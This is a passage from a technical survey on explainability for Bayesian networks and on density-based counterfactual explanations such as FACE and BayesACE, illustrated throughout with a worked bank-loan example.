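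Sufficient reasons can also be long and numerous. Shih and colleagues trained a simple network to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, and it was 91.0% accurate. The resulting diagram had 630 nodes. For one Republican whom the network classified correctly, they found 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest of which listed nine votes. The explanation can be shorter if it covers only his yes votes. He voted yes seven times, and could have reversed four of those votes without changing the classification if his other votes stayed the same.

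Producing the diagram may be infeasible for large networks. Shih and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. For the simplest kind of network classifier, with n yes/no features, their upper bound on the diagram's size grows as 2^(n/2), which is about a million for 40 features. Actual diagrams can be much smaller.

Derks and de Waal are more concerned with whether someone is ready to decide. One tool for this is the same-decision probability, the chance that the decision would stay the same if the missing information came in. Suppose the bank knows only that an applicant has no steady job. The probability of repayment is 0.61, so the bank refuses. It would still refuse after learning the applicant's income and debt only if income were low and debt high, so the same-decision probability is 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.32. In the other 68% of cases, those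 two facts would turn the refusal into an approval. For an applicant known only to have a steady job, the bank approves, and the same-decision probability is 0.92. This seems more useful to a loan officer than most of the explanations above, since the officer can use it to decide when to ask for more information.

### Turning the calculation into sentences

Explaining the reasoning means describing how a piece of evidence changed a probability. The change can be surprising even at a single node. Sember and Zukerman (1989), in *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, describe a node with three competing hypotheses. New information increases the support for one of them by 10%, but its probability falls from 0.452 to 0.429. Their system explains that the evidence has practically ruled out the third hypothesis, leaving two to compete, and that support for the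 other one grew by more than 20%. They report that such explanations appeared to satisfy users with varied backgrounds, but give no figures and call for extensive testing.

For whole networks, *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) traces the routes by which evidence reaches the variable of interest. A factor argument is one such route, or several that work together. At each step, the method multiplies the next probability table by the changes calculated so far and adds up the entries for each value of the next variable. It then divides each sum by what it would have been without those changes.

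In the loan network, the route from "no steady job" to default has two steps:

1. The table for income gives 0.8 for low and 0.2 for high. The sums without the evidence are 1 and 1, so the odds of low income rise by a factor of 4, or 1.39 on a log scale.
2. For default, the sum is 0.2 · (0.05 + 0.2) + 0.8 · (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.85, against 1.25 without the change. For repayment it is 1.15, against 2.75. The odds of default therefore rise by a factor of (0.85 / 1.25) / (1.15 / 2.75) = 1.63, or 0.49 on a log scale.

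The program translates log values between 1 and 10 as "strongly", between 0.5 and 1 as "moderately", and between 0.1 and 0.5 as "weakly". The bank's customer would in effect read that having no steady job makes low income strongly more likely, and this makes default weakly more likely.

That last word is slightly wrong, because the exact calculation gives a log change of 0.69, which counts as "moderately". The shortcut ignores that most borrowers have a high income to begin with. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their method is an approximation. They compared its probabilities with those of a standard algorithm on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, and found average errors of 0.07 to 0.14 but rank correlations of at least 0.92. The method also tended to overstate the strength of an argument, although it understates it in this example. It is therefore better at identifying the important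 routes than at estimating their strength.

The program also has to determine whether to present two arguments together. Suppose C is true exactly when A and B are both true, and A and B each have a 50% chance. By the method's calculation, learning that A is true multiplies the odds of C by 3, and so does learning that B is true. Presented separately, the two arguments would imply a factor of 9, but C is certain once both A and B are known to be true. The program compares the joint effect with the product of the separate effects, and combines the arguments if the difference exceeds a threshold. Checking all the combinations gets slow, and Sevilla and colleagues recommend the method for networks of around 20 variables.

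The template's wording is more worrying. It uses "causes" when a step follows an arrow and "is evidence that" when a step goes against one. If an algorithm learned the arrows from data, they may not represent causes, and a reader of the text could not tell whether they do.

### What users made of the explanations

Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, surveyed 20 people, only three of whom claimed basic knowledge of Bayesian networks. The participants saw a network about a homicide case and four explanations of it: a tree of arguments, a set of scenarios, a table with three levels of detail, and a description in words of the most probable explanation. Thirteen people could not draw a conclusion from the table. The scenarios left the fewest doubts, but the network came from the paper that proposed the scenario method, which may have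 given the scenarios an advantage.

Eleven of the 20 participants said the network itself gave them the most insight, while four chose the scenarios and three chose the text. This mildly supports the view that the graph is already an explanation. However, Butz and colleagues recorded whether people felt able to reach a conclusion and did not check whether the conclusion was right. A later journal article on the four methods, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), also measured perceived understanding.

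Sevilla and colleagues tested factor arguments on 25 people from their professional network, mostly in computer science and engineering. Only two were experienced users of Bayesian networks, and seven had never heard of them. After dropping four participants who had misunderstood or rushed the task, they compared factor arguments with a plain statement of how the probability had changed, and with a method that sorts evidence into supporting and non-supporting. All three types of explanation came with pictures of the network.

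Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation helped them understand why the probability had changed. Factor arguments scored 4.1, the plain statement 3.24 and the sorting method 3.15. Factor arguments also got 27 votes for best explanation, against 9 and 5 for the other two. Since 21 people cast these 41 votes, the votes are not independent, and the result is probably less certain than the significance test suggests. Participants did not find factor arguments significantly easier to follow than the plain statement (3.83 against 3.63), and some complained of too much detail.

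*Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) tested factor arguments in a larger study of 124 people, who needed no knowledge of the subject. Participants read an introduction, took a five-question quiz, and then saw a prediction about car insurance, first without an explanation and then with one. Many thought the prediction was justified even without an explanation, but adding one significantly improved participants' ratings of understanding and trust.

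Everyone saw the two versions in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the problem. The study also didn't include a faulty explanation, which would have shown whether trust rose only when it should. Babakov and colleagues left the concept of explaining away out of the introduction because they thought it might be too hard for the public, even though the insurance scenarios involved it.

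The largest recent experiment did score people's answers. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, gave 240 adults causal graphs about private tutoring and monetary policy. Along with the graphs, half got a direct description of the relationships, and half got a story of almost the same length with the same facts. Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which variables to hold fixed when estimating the total effect of tutoring.

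In the main analysis, the odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with the story, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, so the effect could be large in either direction. A second analysis, which estimated the average effect across the whole group, gave an odds ratio of 1.89 with an interval from 1.02 to 3.48. The clearest advantage was on the two questions about total effects. With only two questions of each type, this result is a better reason to run another experiment than a basis for designing software. Because both groups received a text, we can't tell from this experiment whether either text was better than the graph alone.

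Deng and colleagues also watched 24 other people use the graph, the description and the story however they liked. The participants generally started with the graph and the numbers, and turned to the text when they were unsure of a direction, didn't know the subject, or saw several competing paths. They then checked what they had read against the graph or another source.

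## When does a Bayesian network stop being transparent?

The arrows in a Bayesian network show one way of factorizing the joint distribution, and there is usually more than one. Someone who sees the arrow from "steady job" to "high income" in the loan network will probably take it to mean that steady jobs raise incomes, but the definition of a Bayesian network doesn't support that reading.

### Reversing an arrow

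Suppose the bank turns the first arrow around, so that the graph becomes

J ← I → R ← H.

The probability of a high income is now 0.62 for everyone, and the probability of a steady job is 0.903 with a high income and 0.368 without. These numbers follow from the old ones by Bayes' rule (for example, 0.7 · 0.8 / 0.62 = 0.903), and the numbers at H and R stay the same. The probability of every kind of borrower also stays the same. For example, the probability of a borrower with a steady job, high income and low debt who repaid is still 0.62 · 0.903 · 0.6 · 0.95 = 0.319.

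DAGs that encode the same conditional independencies are Markov equivalent. As Kitson and colleagues explain, two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, which are colliders whose parents have no arrow between them. Reversing J → I preserves both properties, but reversing I → R removes the collider at R and creates a new one at I. The loan network is therefore equivalent to exactly one other DAG.

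Both graphs fit any set of records equally well, but if their arrows stood for causes, they would imply different effects for an intervention. Giving every borrower a steady job would raise the share who repay from 0.757 to 0.82 if the arrow runs from job to income, but would leave it at 0.757 if the arrow runs from income to job. *Causality* (2018) gives a similar example with two graphs of one distribution. A path of arrows leads from education to earnings in only one of them, so arrows can't always stand for causes.

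The reversal also changes the explanation we read from the graph. Without a steady job, the borrower above has a log-likelihood about 2.2 lower, and the original network attributes 0.8 of this to the job and 1.4 to income. In the reversed network, income has no parents, so its term doesn't change and the network attributes all 2.2 to the job. The total depends only on the distribution, but the split also depends on the direction of the edge, which the data can't determine.

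The best reply is to show the reader the whole equivalence class in one picture:

J — I → R ← H.

A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) has an undirected line wherever equivalent graphs disagree about the direction. It keeps all the independencies and predictions, because these are the same for every graph in the class. A bank that uses the network only to check whether cases are plausible therefore loses nothing by leaving such lines undirected.

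*The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2022) lists the share of arrows that become plain lines in 16 networks that researchers use as test cases. The median is about 22%, and the range runs from 0% to 100% in a network of signalling proteins, where all 17 arrows become plain lines.

### When an arrow may stand for a cause

Even an arrow that points the same way in every equivalent graph need not be causal. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) calls the causal reading "a potentially dangerous move" and prefers to add interventions to the graph as separate nodes. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, list four assumptions that an algorithm needs before it can infer causes from independencies:

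- **Causal Markov condition:** given its direct causes, each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect.
- **Faithfulness:** the graph shows every independence in the distribution, so no two effects happen to cancel out.
- **Causal sufficiency:** no unrecorded variable is a common cause of two recorded ones.
- **Correct statistical decisions:** the independence tests gave the right answers.

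Averin and colleagues consider the last of these the most fragile in practice.

Even if all four hold, the line between job and income stays undirected, so the bank needs other information. An experiment would be enough, because according to *Causal Structure Learning* (2022), intervening on one variable, in addition to ordinary observation, settles the direction of every arrow between it and its neighbours. Assumptions about the form of the distribution can sometimes replace an experiment. *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) mentions normally distributed variables with equal variances as one such case, but for categories such as "steady job", observational data alone can't separate equivalent graphs. The bank could also rely on background knowledge, for example that a job came before the income it pays.

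### How an algorithm finds a graph

So far the bank has drawn its own graph, but often an algorithm learns the graph from records instead. Kitson and colleagues give the number of possible DAGs as 543 for four variables and about 787 billion for eight. Finding the best DAG is NP-hard even if each node can have at most three parents.

Score-based algorithms give each graph a number and look for the highest. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

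BIC = log-likelihood of the data − (ln N / 2) · F,

where N is the number of records and F is the number of probabilities the network needs. With 1,000 borrowers, each extra probability has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 3.45. An arrow between job and income costs one extra probability and raises the log-likelihood by about 164, so it goes in. An arrow between job and debt, which are independent, gains about 0.5 on average through chance patterns, and more than 3.45 in fewer than 1% of samples.

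Hill-climbing is the simplest search. It starts with no arrows. At each step it tries every addition, removal or reversal of one arrow and makes the change that raises the score most, stopping when no change helps. Equivalent graphs have the same BIC, so the two possible directions of the first arrow always tie. Many programs break ties by the order of the columns in the data file.

Constraint-based algorithms use independence tests. The best known, PC, starts by joining every pair of variables and removes a line whenever it finds the pair independent, either outright or given some of the others. With perfect tests on the loan data, it would work as follows:

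1. Job and debt are independent, and so are income and debt, so both lines go.
2. Job and repayment are independent given income, so that line goes too, leaving J — I — R — H.
3. Income and debt were independent without knowing repayment, so R must be a collider: I → R ← H.
4. Job and repayment became independent only once income was known, so I is not a collider, and the line between J and I stays undirected.

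This is the correct equivalence class, and an auditor can trace each missing line to a particular test. But an error in one test can also affect other lines. If a test misses the dependence between debt and repayment because the sample is small, the graph loses both the line between them and the evidence for the direction of I → R.

### How much learned graphs change

Kitson and Constantinou generated data from their 16 networks, so they knew the correct graphs. They measured accuracy by F1, which is 1 if the learned equivalence class is exactly right and 0 if none of its lines or arrows is right. Moving from the worst column order to the best raised hill-climbing's F1 by 0.412 on average, while using a hundred times as much data raised it by only 0.161. The worst order is an extreme case because it makes every tie go the wrong way, but moving from alphabetical order to the best still raised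 F1 by 0.215. A version of PC was much less sensitive to column order, with a change in F1 of 0.036.

The learned graphs differed much less in log-likelihood than in F1 score, so a bank that checked only how well its network fits would hardly notice the problem. This is an example of a Rashomon set, a collection of models with nearly equal accuracy, and its members can have quite different graphs.

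Kitson and Constantinou (2025), in *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms*, largely fixed the dependence on column order by computing an order from the data. On 17 networks of categorical variables, the typical spread in F1 between reorderings of the same data fell from 0.083 to 0.004. The average F1 rose only from 0.44 to 0.50, so the algorithm now gives nearly the same graph each time, but that graph is still often wrong. Some of the error comes from BIC, the score used to compare graphs. In nine of the 17 networks, the true graph scored worse on average than a graph with no arrows, because many of the samples were too small to justify the true graph's large probability tables.

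Graphs learned from real data are less consistent. In *Shaky Structures*, Hulse, Eisty and Menzies (2025) ran four algorithms on 23 data sets about software projects. They measured the overlap between two graphs as the number of arrows they share divided by the number that appear in at least one. The median overlap between graphs from two algorithms on the same data was 0.25, which is what two graphs of ten arrows each would score if they shared four. When they repeatedly removed a random 10% of the records and reran the same algorithm, the average overlap ranged from 0.29 to 0.84, depending on the algorithm and the task. In one project, the graph for an early release had arrows from bugs to lines of code, and the graph for a later release had an arrow from lines of code to bugs.

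This measure is somewhat harsh because it counts a reversed arrow as a complete mismatch even if the two graphs are Markov equivalent, but that can't explain the most extreme results. Constantinou, Kitson and colleagues (2023), in *Open problems in causal structure learning*, applied many algorithms to one data set with 17 variables, covering 866 days of the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK. The learned graphs had between 7 and 98 edges, and their tables needed between 162 and more than 5 billion probabilities. The graphs differed only trivially in their predictions, but considerably in the simulated effects of interventions.

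The pandemic was a hard test because the algorithms treat each day as unrelated to the day before, and a DAG can't include the loop in which infections lead to lockdowns and lockdowns reduce infections. A bank's records of separate borrowers may well give steadier results.

### Averaging and expert knowledge

One remedy is to learn many graphs and keep the arrows that recur. Constantinou and colleagues built an average graph for each group of graphs, keeping the arrows that appeared in at least about a third of them. They labelled each arrow with the number of graphs that contained it, so a reader can see which arrows are doubtful. The average graphs were more realistic than most single graphs, but they still depended on which graphs were averaged. Turning one average graph into another took 10 changes for the most similar pair and more than 60 for the least similar.

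Another remedy is to let experts require or forbid certain arrows. A lender could rule out an arrow from repayment to the income recorded on the application, because repayment comes later. This seems the most useful remedy where the order of events is clear, but it helps less where the experts are unsure. Constantinou and colleagues also drew a graph of the pandemic from their own knowledge, and each started with a different one. None of them was an epidemiologist, so their final graph is a poor standard for judging the algorithms.

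### Hidden variables and broad categories

A graph can also mislead when the records omit a common cause. Suppose the local economy affects both jobs and debt, but the bank doesn't record the state of the economy. Job and debt are then dependent, and an algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency (that no common causes are missing) will join them even though neither affects the other. The line correctly represents a dependence in the bank's records, but it would be wrong to read it as cause and effect.

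Some algorithms allow for hidden causes. FCI, a relative of PC, puts a small circle at the end of a line if the independencies don't determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. The circles show what is uncertain, but they make the graph harder to read. The approach is also not very reliable yet. In the pandemic data, the algorithms that looked for hidden causes found them in different places.

Discretization, or replacing amounts with categories, causes a subtler error. Suppose that repayment depends only on exact income, and that the chance of repaying is 0.80 for middle incomes and 0.95 for top ones. The bank records both groups as "high". Among its high-income borrowers, a quarter of those with steady jobs and three quarters of those without are in the middle group. Borrowers with steady jobs then repay with probability 0.91 and the others with probability 0.84. Job status still helps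 predict repayment once *recorded* income is known, so the chain from job to income to repayment, which holds for exact income, is false for the bank's records.

*A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2024) traces the error to this mismatch between the recorded categories and the underlying amounts, and proposes a test that estimates how the amounts are related. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, point out that earlier corrections lost information by reducing the data to two categories, and propose a test that avoids this loss. Using the original amounts would be simpler, if the bank still has them, but not always safer, since the densest graphs of the pandemic came from algorithms that worked with amounts.

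### Networks too large to read

The number of nodes is a poor guide to how readable a network is, although a network of 126 environmental variables is too large to display whole. Kitson and Constantinou's 2025 tests included a patient-monitoring network with 37 nodes and a wheat-mildew network with 35, each with 46 arrows. The first needs 509 probabilities and the second 540,150. No node in the mildew network has more than three parents, but probability tables also grow quickly when each parent has many values.

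A formula can replace a large table. One example is the noisy-OR, which Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, use for an effect with two possible causes:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂).

Here b is the chance of the effect without either cause, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and the factor for an absent cause is left out. With ten yes/no causes, the formula needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024, but it assumes that the causes work separately. In the loan network, default has probability 0.05 with neither low income nor high debt, 0.3 with low income alone and 0.2 with high debt alone. From these figures, a noisy-OR would give a probability of 0.41 with both, while the bank's table gives 0.7.

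Readable tables don't guarantee that a person can follow the model's conclusions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) distinguishes decomposability, where each part of a model can be explained, from simulatability, where a person can think through the whole model. In the loan network, anyone can look up the probability that a borrower with low income and high debt repays, which is 0.3. But few people could work out in their heads that a defaulter's probability of high debt rises from 0.642 to 0.667 if the defaulter had a steady job, because even with only four variables this takes a sum over incomes and a division. A large network with small tables is decomposable but no longer simulatable, while a normalizing flow is generally neither.

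Computers have trouble with large networks too. Exact inference, which means calculating the probability of some variables given others, is NP-hard in general, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Coin flips stand for the unknown yes/no answers, other nodes check each rule, and a last node is true only if every rule holds. The probability that this last node is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast inference method for all networks would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

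In a large, densely connected network, it can be slow to compute an exact answer to a question about an applicant whose debt is unknown. This weakens one advantage of Bayesian networks over flows, which is that such questions are easy to answer. Networks shaped like trees, or close to it, avoid the problem. The probability of a case with no missing values stays easy to compute in any network.

### Misreading a small graph

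Even a small, correct graph can be misread. *An Algorithm for Finding Minimum d-Separating Sets in Belief Networks* (2013) calls d-separation "quite a subtle concept", harder to interpret than separation in a graph without arrows. *Once Upon A Time In Visualization* (Choudhry, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) also describes directed acyclic graphs as difficult for people to interpret. Some respondents to a survey by Butz and colleagues complained that nobody had explained what the arrows meant.

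Colliders, where two causes share an effect, are particularly hard to reason about. Dettki and colleagues compared language models with 48 students from an earlier experiment, who had read about two independent causes of one effect and estimated probabilities from 0 to 100. The students showed only weak explaining away. Once they knew the effect had occurred, learning that one cause was present lowered their estimates for the other by only about 10 points. They also treated the causes as linked when they knew nothing about the effect, although the instructions described them as independent. The instructions gave no base rates, so explaining away had no exact right answer, but treating independent causes as linked is an error whatever the base rates are.

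A loan officer who makes the same mistake would see a connection between income and debt that the graph rules out. Some independencies also aren't visible in any graph. If debt affected repayment only for borrowers with low incomes, the graph would still have an arrow from debt to repayment, and only the table would show that debt makes no difference for other borrowers. *Visualizing the Consequences of Evidence in Bayesian Networks* (2017) therefore proposes showing users what changes in a network when new evidence comes in, much as programmers compare two versions of a file. The user then relies on software to read the model, but if the software uses exact inference, its answers match the network's probabilities.

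## How does a density model lead to advice that someone could follow?

A density floor keeps a search from recommending a case that almost never occurs, but the advice must also be actionable, meaning that the applicant could realistically get from her actual case to the recommended one. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of a lender telling low-skilled mortgage applicants to double their salary. Many people earn that much, so the recommended case is plausible, but these applicants may need new skills before they can earn it.

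The nearest-case search of Wachter and colleagues returns only an end point, so it can't show the steps leading there. Poyiadzi and colleagues proposed searching for a path that stays where data are dense. The Bayesian network method also searches for such a path, but uses a density model in place of the data.

### A path through past cases

FACE, short for "feasible and actionable counterfactual explanations", uses the training data as stepping stones. For a refused loan applicant, it works as follows:

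1. Make the applicant and every past applicant a node, and link two nodes if their features are within a chosen distance.
2. Remove links that stand for impossible changes, such as becoming younger.
3. Give each link a cost, which is its length times −log p at its midpoint.
4. Mark as targets the past applicants whom the bank's model approves with enough confidence and whose density is above a floor.
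5. Find the cheapest route to any target with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths.

The applicant can add conditions of her own. If she is unwilling to get divorced, the program removes the links that involve a divorce. She can also say that changing jobs would be twice as hard for her as some other change, but then the program has to build a new graph.

The results depend on which points FACE links. Poyiadzi and colleagues tried several settings on a toy data set. When they linked each point to two neighbours within a distance of 0.25, FACE found no counterfactual. Four neighbours within 0.35 gave a good one, and ten within 0.80 gave a bad one. They could judge the counterfactuals by looking at a plot, which a bank could not do with 20 features. On images of handwritten digits, the path from a zero to an eight ran through gradually changing zeros.

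Checking only the midpoint of a link can also miss a gap in the data on either side of it. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) instead samples many points along each link. Its strict rule requires every point to be above the density floor, while a looser rule requires only their average density to be. The looser rule allows bigger steps, but it also lets a path cross a gap if the rest of the link is dense enough. Given a known counterfactual, the method builds a path towards it node by node, so it doesn't need a graph of the whole data set.

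Valero-Leal and colleagues put FACE's worst-case running time at the cube of the number of training points, N. Dijkstra's algorithm takes up to N² steps, and they repeat it for each of up to N targets. This bound seems too high, because a single run already finds the shortest routes from the applicant to all other nodes. Memory may be the more serious limit, since they estimate that a fully linked graph of 100,000 points would need nearly 80 gigabytes.

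FACE can also recommend only cases that are already in the training data. Artelt and Hammer consider this a major drawback where data are sparse, since there may be no suitable case for the next step. It is a privacy problem too, because every step on the path is a real customer's record.

### What a path costs

In theory, FACE minimises the integral of −log p along the path. For a path γ, this cost is

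∫ −log p(γ(t)) · ‖γ′(t)‖ dt,

where γ(t) is a position on the path and ‖γ′(t)‖ dt is the length of a very short piece of it. For a straight piece, the integral equals the length times the average of −log p along it. The cost therefore rises with distance and falls with density.

Suppose the direct route to a loan has length 2, with −log p equal to 4 all along it. A detour through a denser region has length 3, with −log p equal to 3 all along it. Multiplying length by −log p gives 8 for the direct route and 9 for the detour, so the search returns the direct route.

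This only makes sense if the quantity being integrated is positive. Poyiadzi and colleagues require a positive function of the density, but their experiments use −log p, which is negative wherever the density exceeds 1. Their algorithm assumes a density estimator with values between 0 and 1, but a normally distributed feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of 3.99 at its mean, so −log p is −1.38 there. In such a region, each extra unit of length lowers a path's total, so the search would favor longer paths, and Dijkstra's algorithm could no longer guarantee finding the path with the lowest total.

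One remedy is to divide p by its highest value before taking the logarithm, and then add a small positive constant. But the size of the constant affects the advice. Subtracting 2 from −log p on both routes above would reduce their totals to 4 and 3, so the method would recommend the detour. Rescaling all the features by the same factor also shifts −log p by a constant, so the choice of units can change the recommended path. A bank should fix the scale and the constant in advance and check how much its advice depends on them.

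### Replacing the data with a density

Valero-Leal and colleagues call their method DAACE, for "data-agnostic actionable counterfactual explanations". It uses the training data once, to learn a density model, and then searches the whole feature space. BayesACE is the version that uses a Bayesian network as the density model.

The search uses an idea from path planning in robotics, where a robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Here the obstacles are regions of low density, which the path can cross, but at a penalty. The path is a chain of straight lines with v bends, where v is a small number the user chooses. With n features, the program has to find n(v + 1) numbers, the coordinates of each bend and of the end point. For income, debt and savings with one bend, that is six numbers.

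The log-likelihood of the end point x′ must be above a threshold α, and the probability of the wanted class, p(y′ given x′), must be above a threshold β. In the experiments, the density model supplies this class probability, so it is both the classifier and the plausibility check. A bank that wanted to explain a separate black box would have to use the black box's score in place of this class probability.

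Valero-Leal and colleagues print the first condition as −log p(x′) > α, but the minus sign appears to be a mistake, and they evidently mean log p(x′) > α. In their application to US counties, they derive an α of −125.47 from log-likelihoods. With that value, the printed condition would accept any case with a log-likelihood below +125.47, including the most improbable ones.

NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm, finds the path. It starts with 100 candidate paths, whose end points come from the density model and meet both conditions. In each round it mixes the coordinates of pairs of candidates, randomly alters some of them, and favors the paths that score better. It stops after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if 20 rounds pass without significant improvement. NSGA-II can also handle several goals at once, so a bank could add a goal such as changing few features.

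A penalty parameter controls how closely the path keeps to dense regions. It applies a non-linear transformation to −log p that penalizes sparse regions disproportionately. Squaring −log p, for example, would change the totals for the two routes above from 8 and 9 to 32 and 27, so the detour would have the lower total. Valero-Leal and colleagues acknowledge that the parameter can be difficult to control and that users may have to try several values.

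A genetic algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best path. Valero-Leal and colleagues point out that dividing the feature space into a finite number of cells turns the problem into an ordinary shortest-path search, which takes polynomial time in the number of cells. This is little help in practice, because dividing each of 20 features into ten intervals would already make 10²⁰ cells.

### Three ways to get the loan

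The loan network shows what a Bayesian network adds to this kind of advice. An applicant has no steady job, a low income and high debt. Her probability of repayment is 0.3, and the bank requires at least 0.7. Three changes would get her the loan:

| Change | Probability of repayment | Job term | Income term | Debt term | Total, −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income only | 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 0.92 | 3.73 |
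| Lower debt only | 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 1.94 |
| Steady job and higher income | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

Each term is −ln of one number in the network's tables, and rounding may make the totals differ slightly from the sums of the terms. Her present total is 2.34. Reducing her debt, or getting both a job and a higher income, would make her more typical, while a higher income alone would make her less typical.

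A search that counts changed features would rate the first two options equally, since each changes one feature. Their densities differ, and the network shows why. The largest term in the table, 1.61, is for having a high income without a steady job, because only 20% of borrowers without steady jobs have a high income. A loan officer could explain this to the applicant, or object that the 20% figure is out of date.

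The totals describe only the end points. Because the variables are yes/no, we measure a path by adding up −ln p for each new situation the applicant passes through, rather than by integrating. If she finds a job first and her income rises later, she passes through a situation with a steady job, low income and high debt, where −ln p is 2.88. The total for the path is then 2.88 + 1.50 = 4.38. If her income rises first, the total is 3.73 + 1.50 = 5.23. Both are higher than the 1.94 for reducing her debt, so the best advice depends on whether the job brings the higher income immediately.

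If the features were amounts, a normalizing flow could also rank the options, but it would return only the total for each. An analyst could change one feature at a time and see how the total changes, but would not get a term for "high income without a steady job".

In a Bayesian network with amounts, the cost of a whole path can split by variable in the same way, because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. This doesn't work if a penalty squares the total, or for the networks in BayesACE, where the outcome is a parent of the features. In those networks, the density of the features is a weighted sum over the possible outcomes, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into terms. A reader could still get a breakdown for one outcome at a time, such as for borrowers who repaid.

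### Why probable does not mean easy

The third option has the lowest total because 56% of borrowers have both a steady job and a high income. That figure doesn't measure how many unemployed people go on to have both, or how long it takes them. The density describes different people at one time, but the applicant needs to know how one person can change. FACE and DAACE both assume that someone could follow a chain of typical cases. Poyiadzi and colleagues left testing how well their counterfactuals match real changes to future work.

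The difficulty of a change also varies from person to person. One applicant might pay off her debt from savings in an afternoon, while another might need ten years. Rudin objects to counterfactual explanations partly for this reason. FACE lets applicants specify how difficult each change would be for them, which helps if they know. The two conditions in DAACE don't rule out impossible changes, such as getting younger, so a bank would have to add a rule against them.

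A likely neighbour is also not a prediction of what an intervention would do. Reversing the arrow between job and income would leave all three totals the same, but getting a job would no longer affect income. The largest term for a higher income alone would become 2.34, for having a high income without a steady job, so the applicant would get the same advice for a different reason.

### Other densities, other searches

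Most other density-based methods look only for a good end point. They differ mainly in the density model they use, which determines what kind of search is possible.

Artelt and Hammer use a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted sum of normal distributions. They replace the sum with its largest component, so the density floor becomes a requirement to be inside one of several ellipsoids. For classifiers such as linear models and decision trees, a program can then solve one easy (convex) problem per ellipsoid and keep the nearest answer. With m components, the replacement underestimates the density by at most a factor of m, so it may reject acceptable cases but never accepts one below the floor. Němeček and colleagues object that such mixtures can't handle categorical features, which are common in credit data.

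Their own method uses a sum-product network, which starts from distributions over single features and combines them by multiplying across groups of features it treats as independent and by taking weighted averages. On a log scale, the products become sums, and the method approximates each average by its largest term. A mixed-integer solver can then handle the whole problem. This software can often prove that its answer is the best possible, but the proof applies to the approximated density, which may be somewhat lower than the network's actual density.

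An earlier method that uses the same kind of density, from *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Shao and Kersting, 2022), is faster but doesn't provide such proofs. It takes one step in the direction that most favors the wanted class, then a second step towards higher density. Shao and Kersting report a high success rate, but the second step isn't guaranteed to keep the case in its new class.

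With a normalizing flow, the search usually follows the slope of the density for many steps. Wielopolski and colleagues turn the floor δ into a penalty, max(δ − p(x′ given y′), 0), which is zero once the case is typical enough. The search can then use the gradient methods that train neural networks and process many applicants at once.

In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) use a flow to address a problem that the other methods do not. By the time an applicant has saved enough to follow the advice, the bank may have retrained its model and may refuse her again. The researchers train 40 versions of the classifier on resampled data, and the flow learns how the density varies with the versions' average probability for a class. The user sets a minimum for this average. A higher minimum moves the recommended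 case further from the decision boundary, so the applicant has to change more, but the advice is more likely to remain valid.

*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) presents DANCE, the closest relative of BayesACE. DANCE penalises changes that violate a graph of dependencies between features, rather than computing a path cost. An algorithm can learn the graph, or an expert can draw it. Some dependencies are linear, so that changing one feature requires a change in another, and others are conditional probabilities, as in a Bayesian network. Bobek and colleagues developed the method with an email marketing company, where advice on a campaign is useless if it conflicts with industry practice. They treat the graph as a set of plausibility constraints and not as a causal model, which seems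 right for a learned graph.

A network can also guide the search for counterfactuals without using its probabilities. *Relation-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2020) builds counterfactuals from relations of influence between variables.

### How hard the search can be

None of these methods can guarantee a quick and optimal answer for every model. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects proven results on this problem, mostly for yes/no features. The basic question is whether a change of at most a given size would flip the decision. An algorithm can answer it in polynomial time for some models, mostly ones that people can also read: decision trees, single linear classifiers and models whose output only ever rises with each feature. The question is NP-hard for neural networks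 with the common ReLU activation and for most kinds of ensembles.

Requiring plausibility can make an easy problem hard. If a neural network determines which cases are plausible, the problem becomes NP-complete even for a single linear classifier. Artelt and colleagues note that researchers have yet to analyse many other definitions of plausibility.

They also prove that even a nearly optimal answer is hard to find in the worst case. Their theorems use the weighted objective of Wachter and colleagues, which adds the error in the score to the size of the change. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an objective within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best for neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees or nearest-neighbour models, even when all features are yes/no. Here n is the size of the model and p(n) can be any polynomial. The proofs encode logic puzzles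 in the model, much like the hardness proof for exact inference in Bayesian networks.

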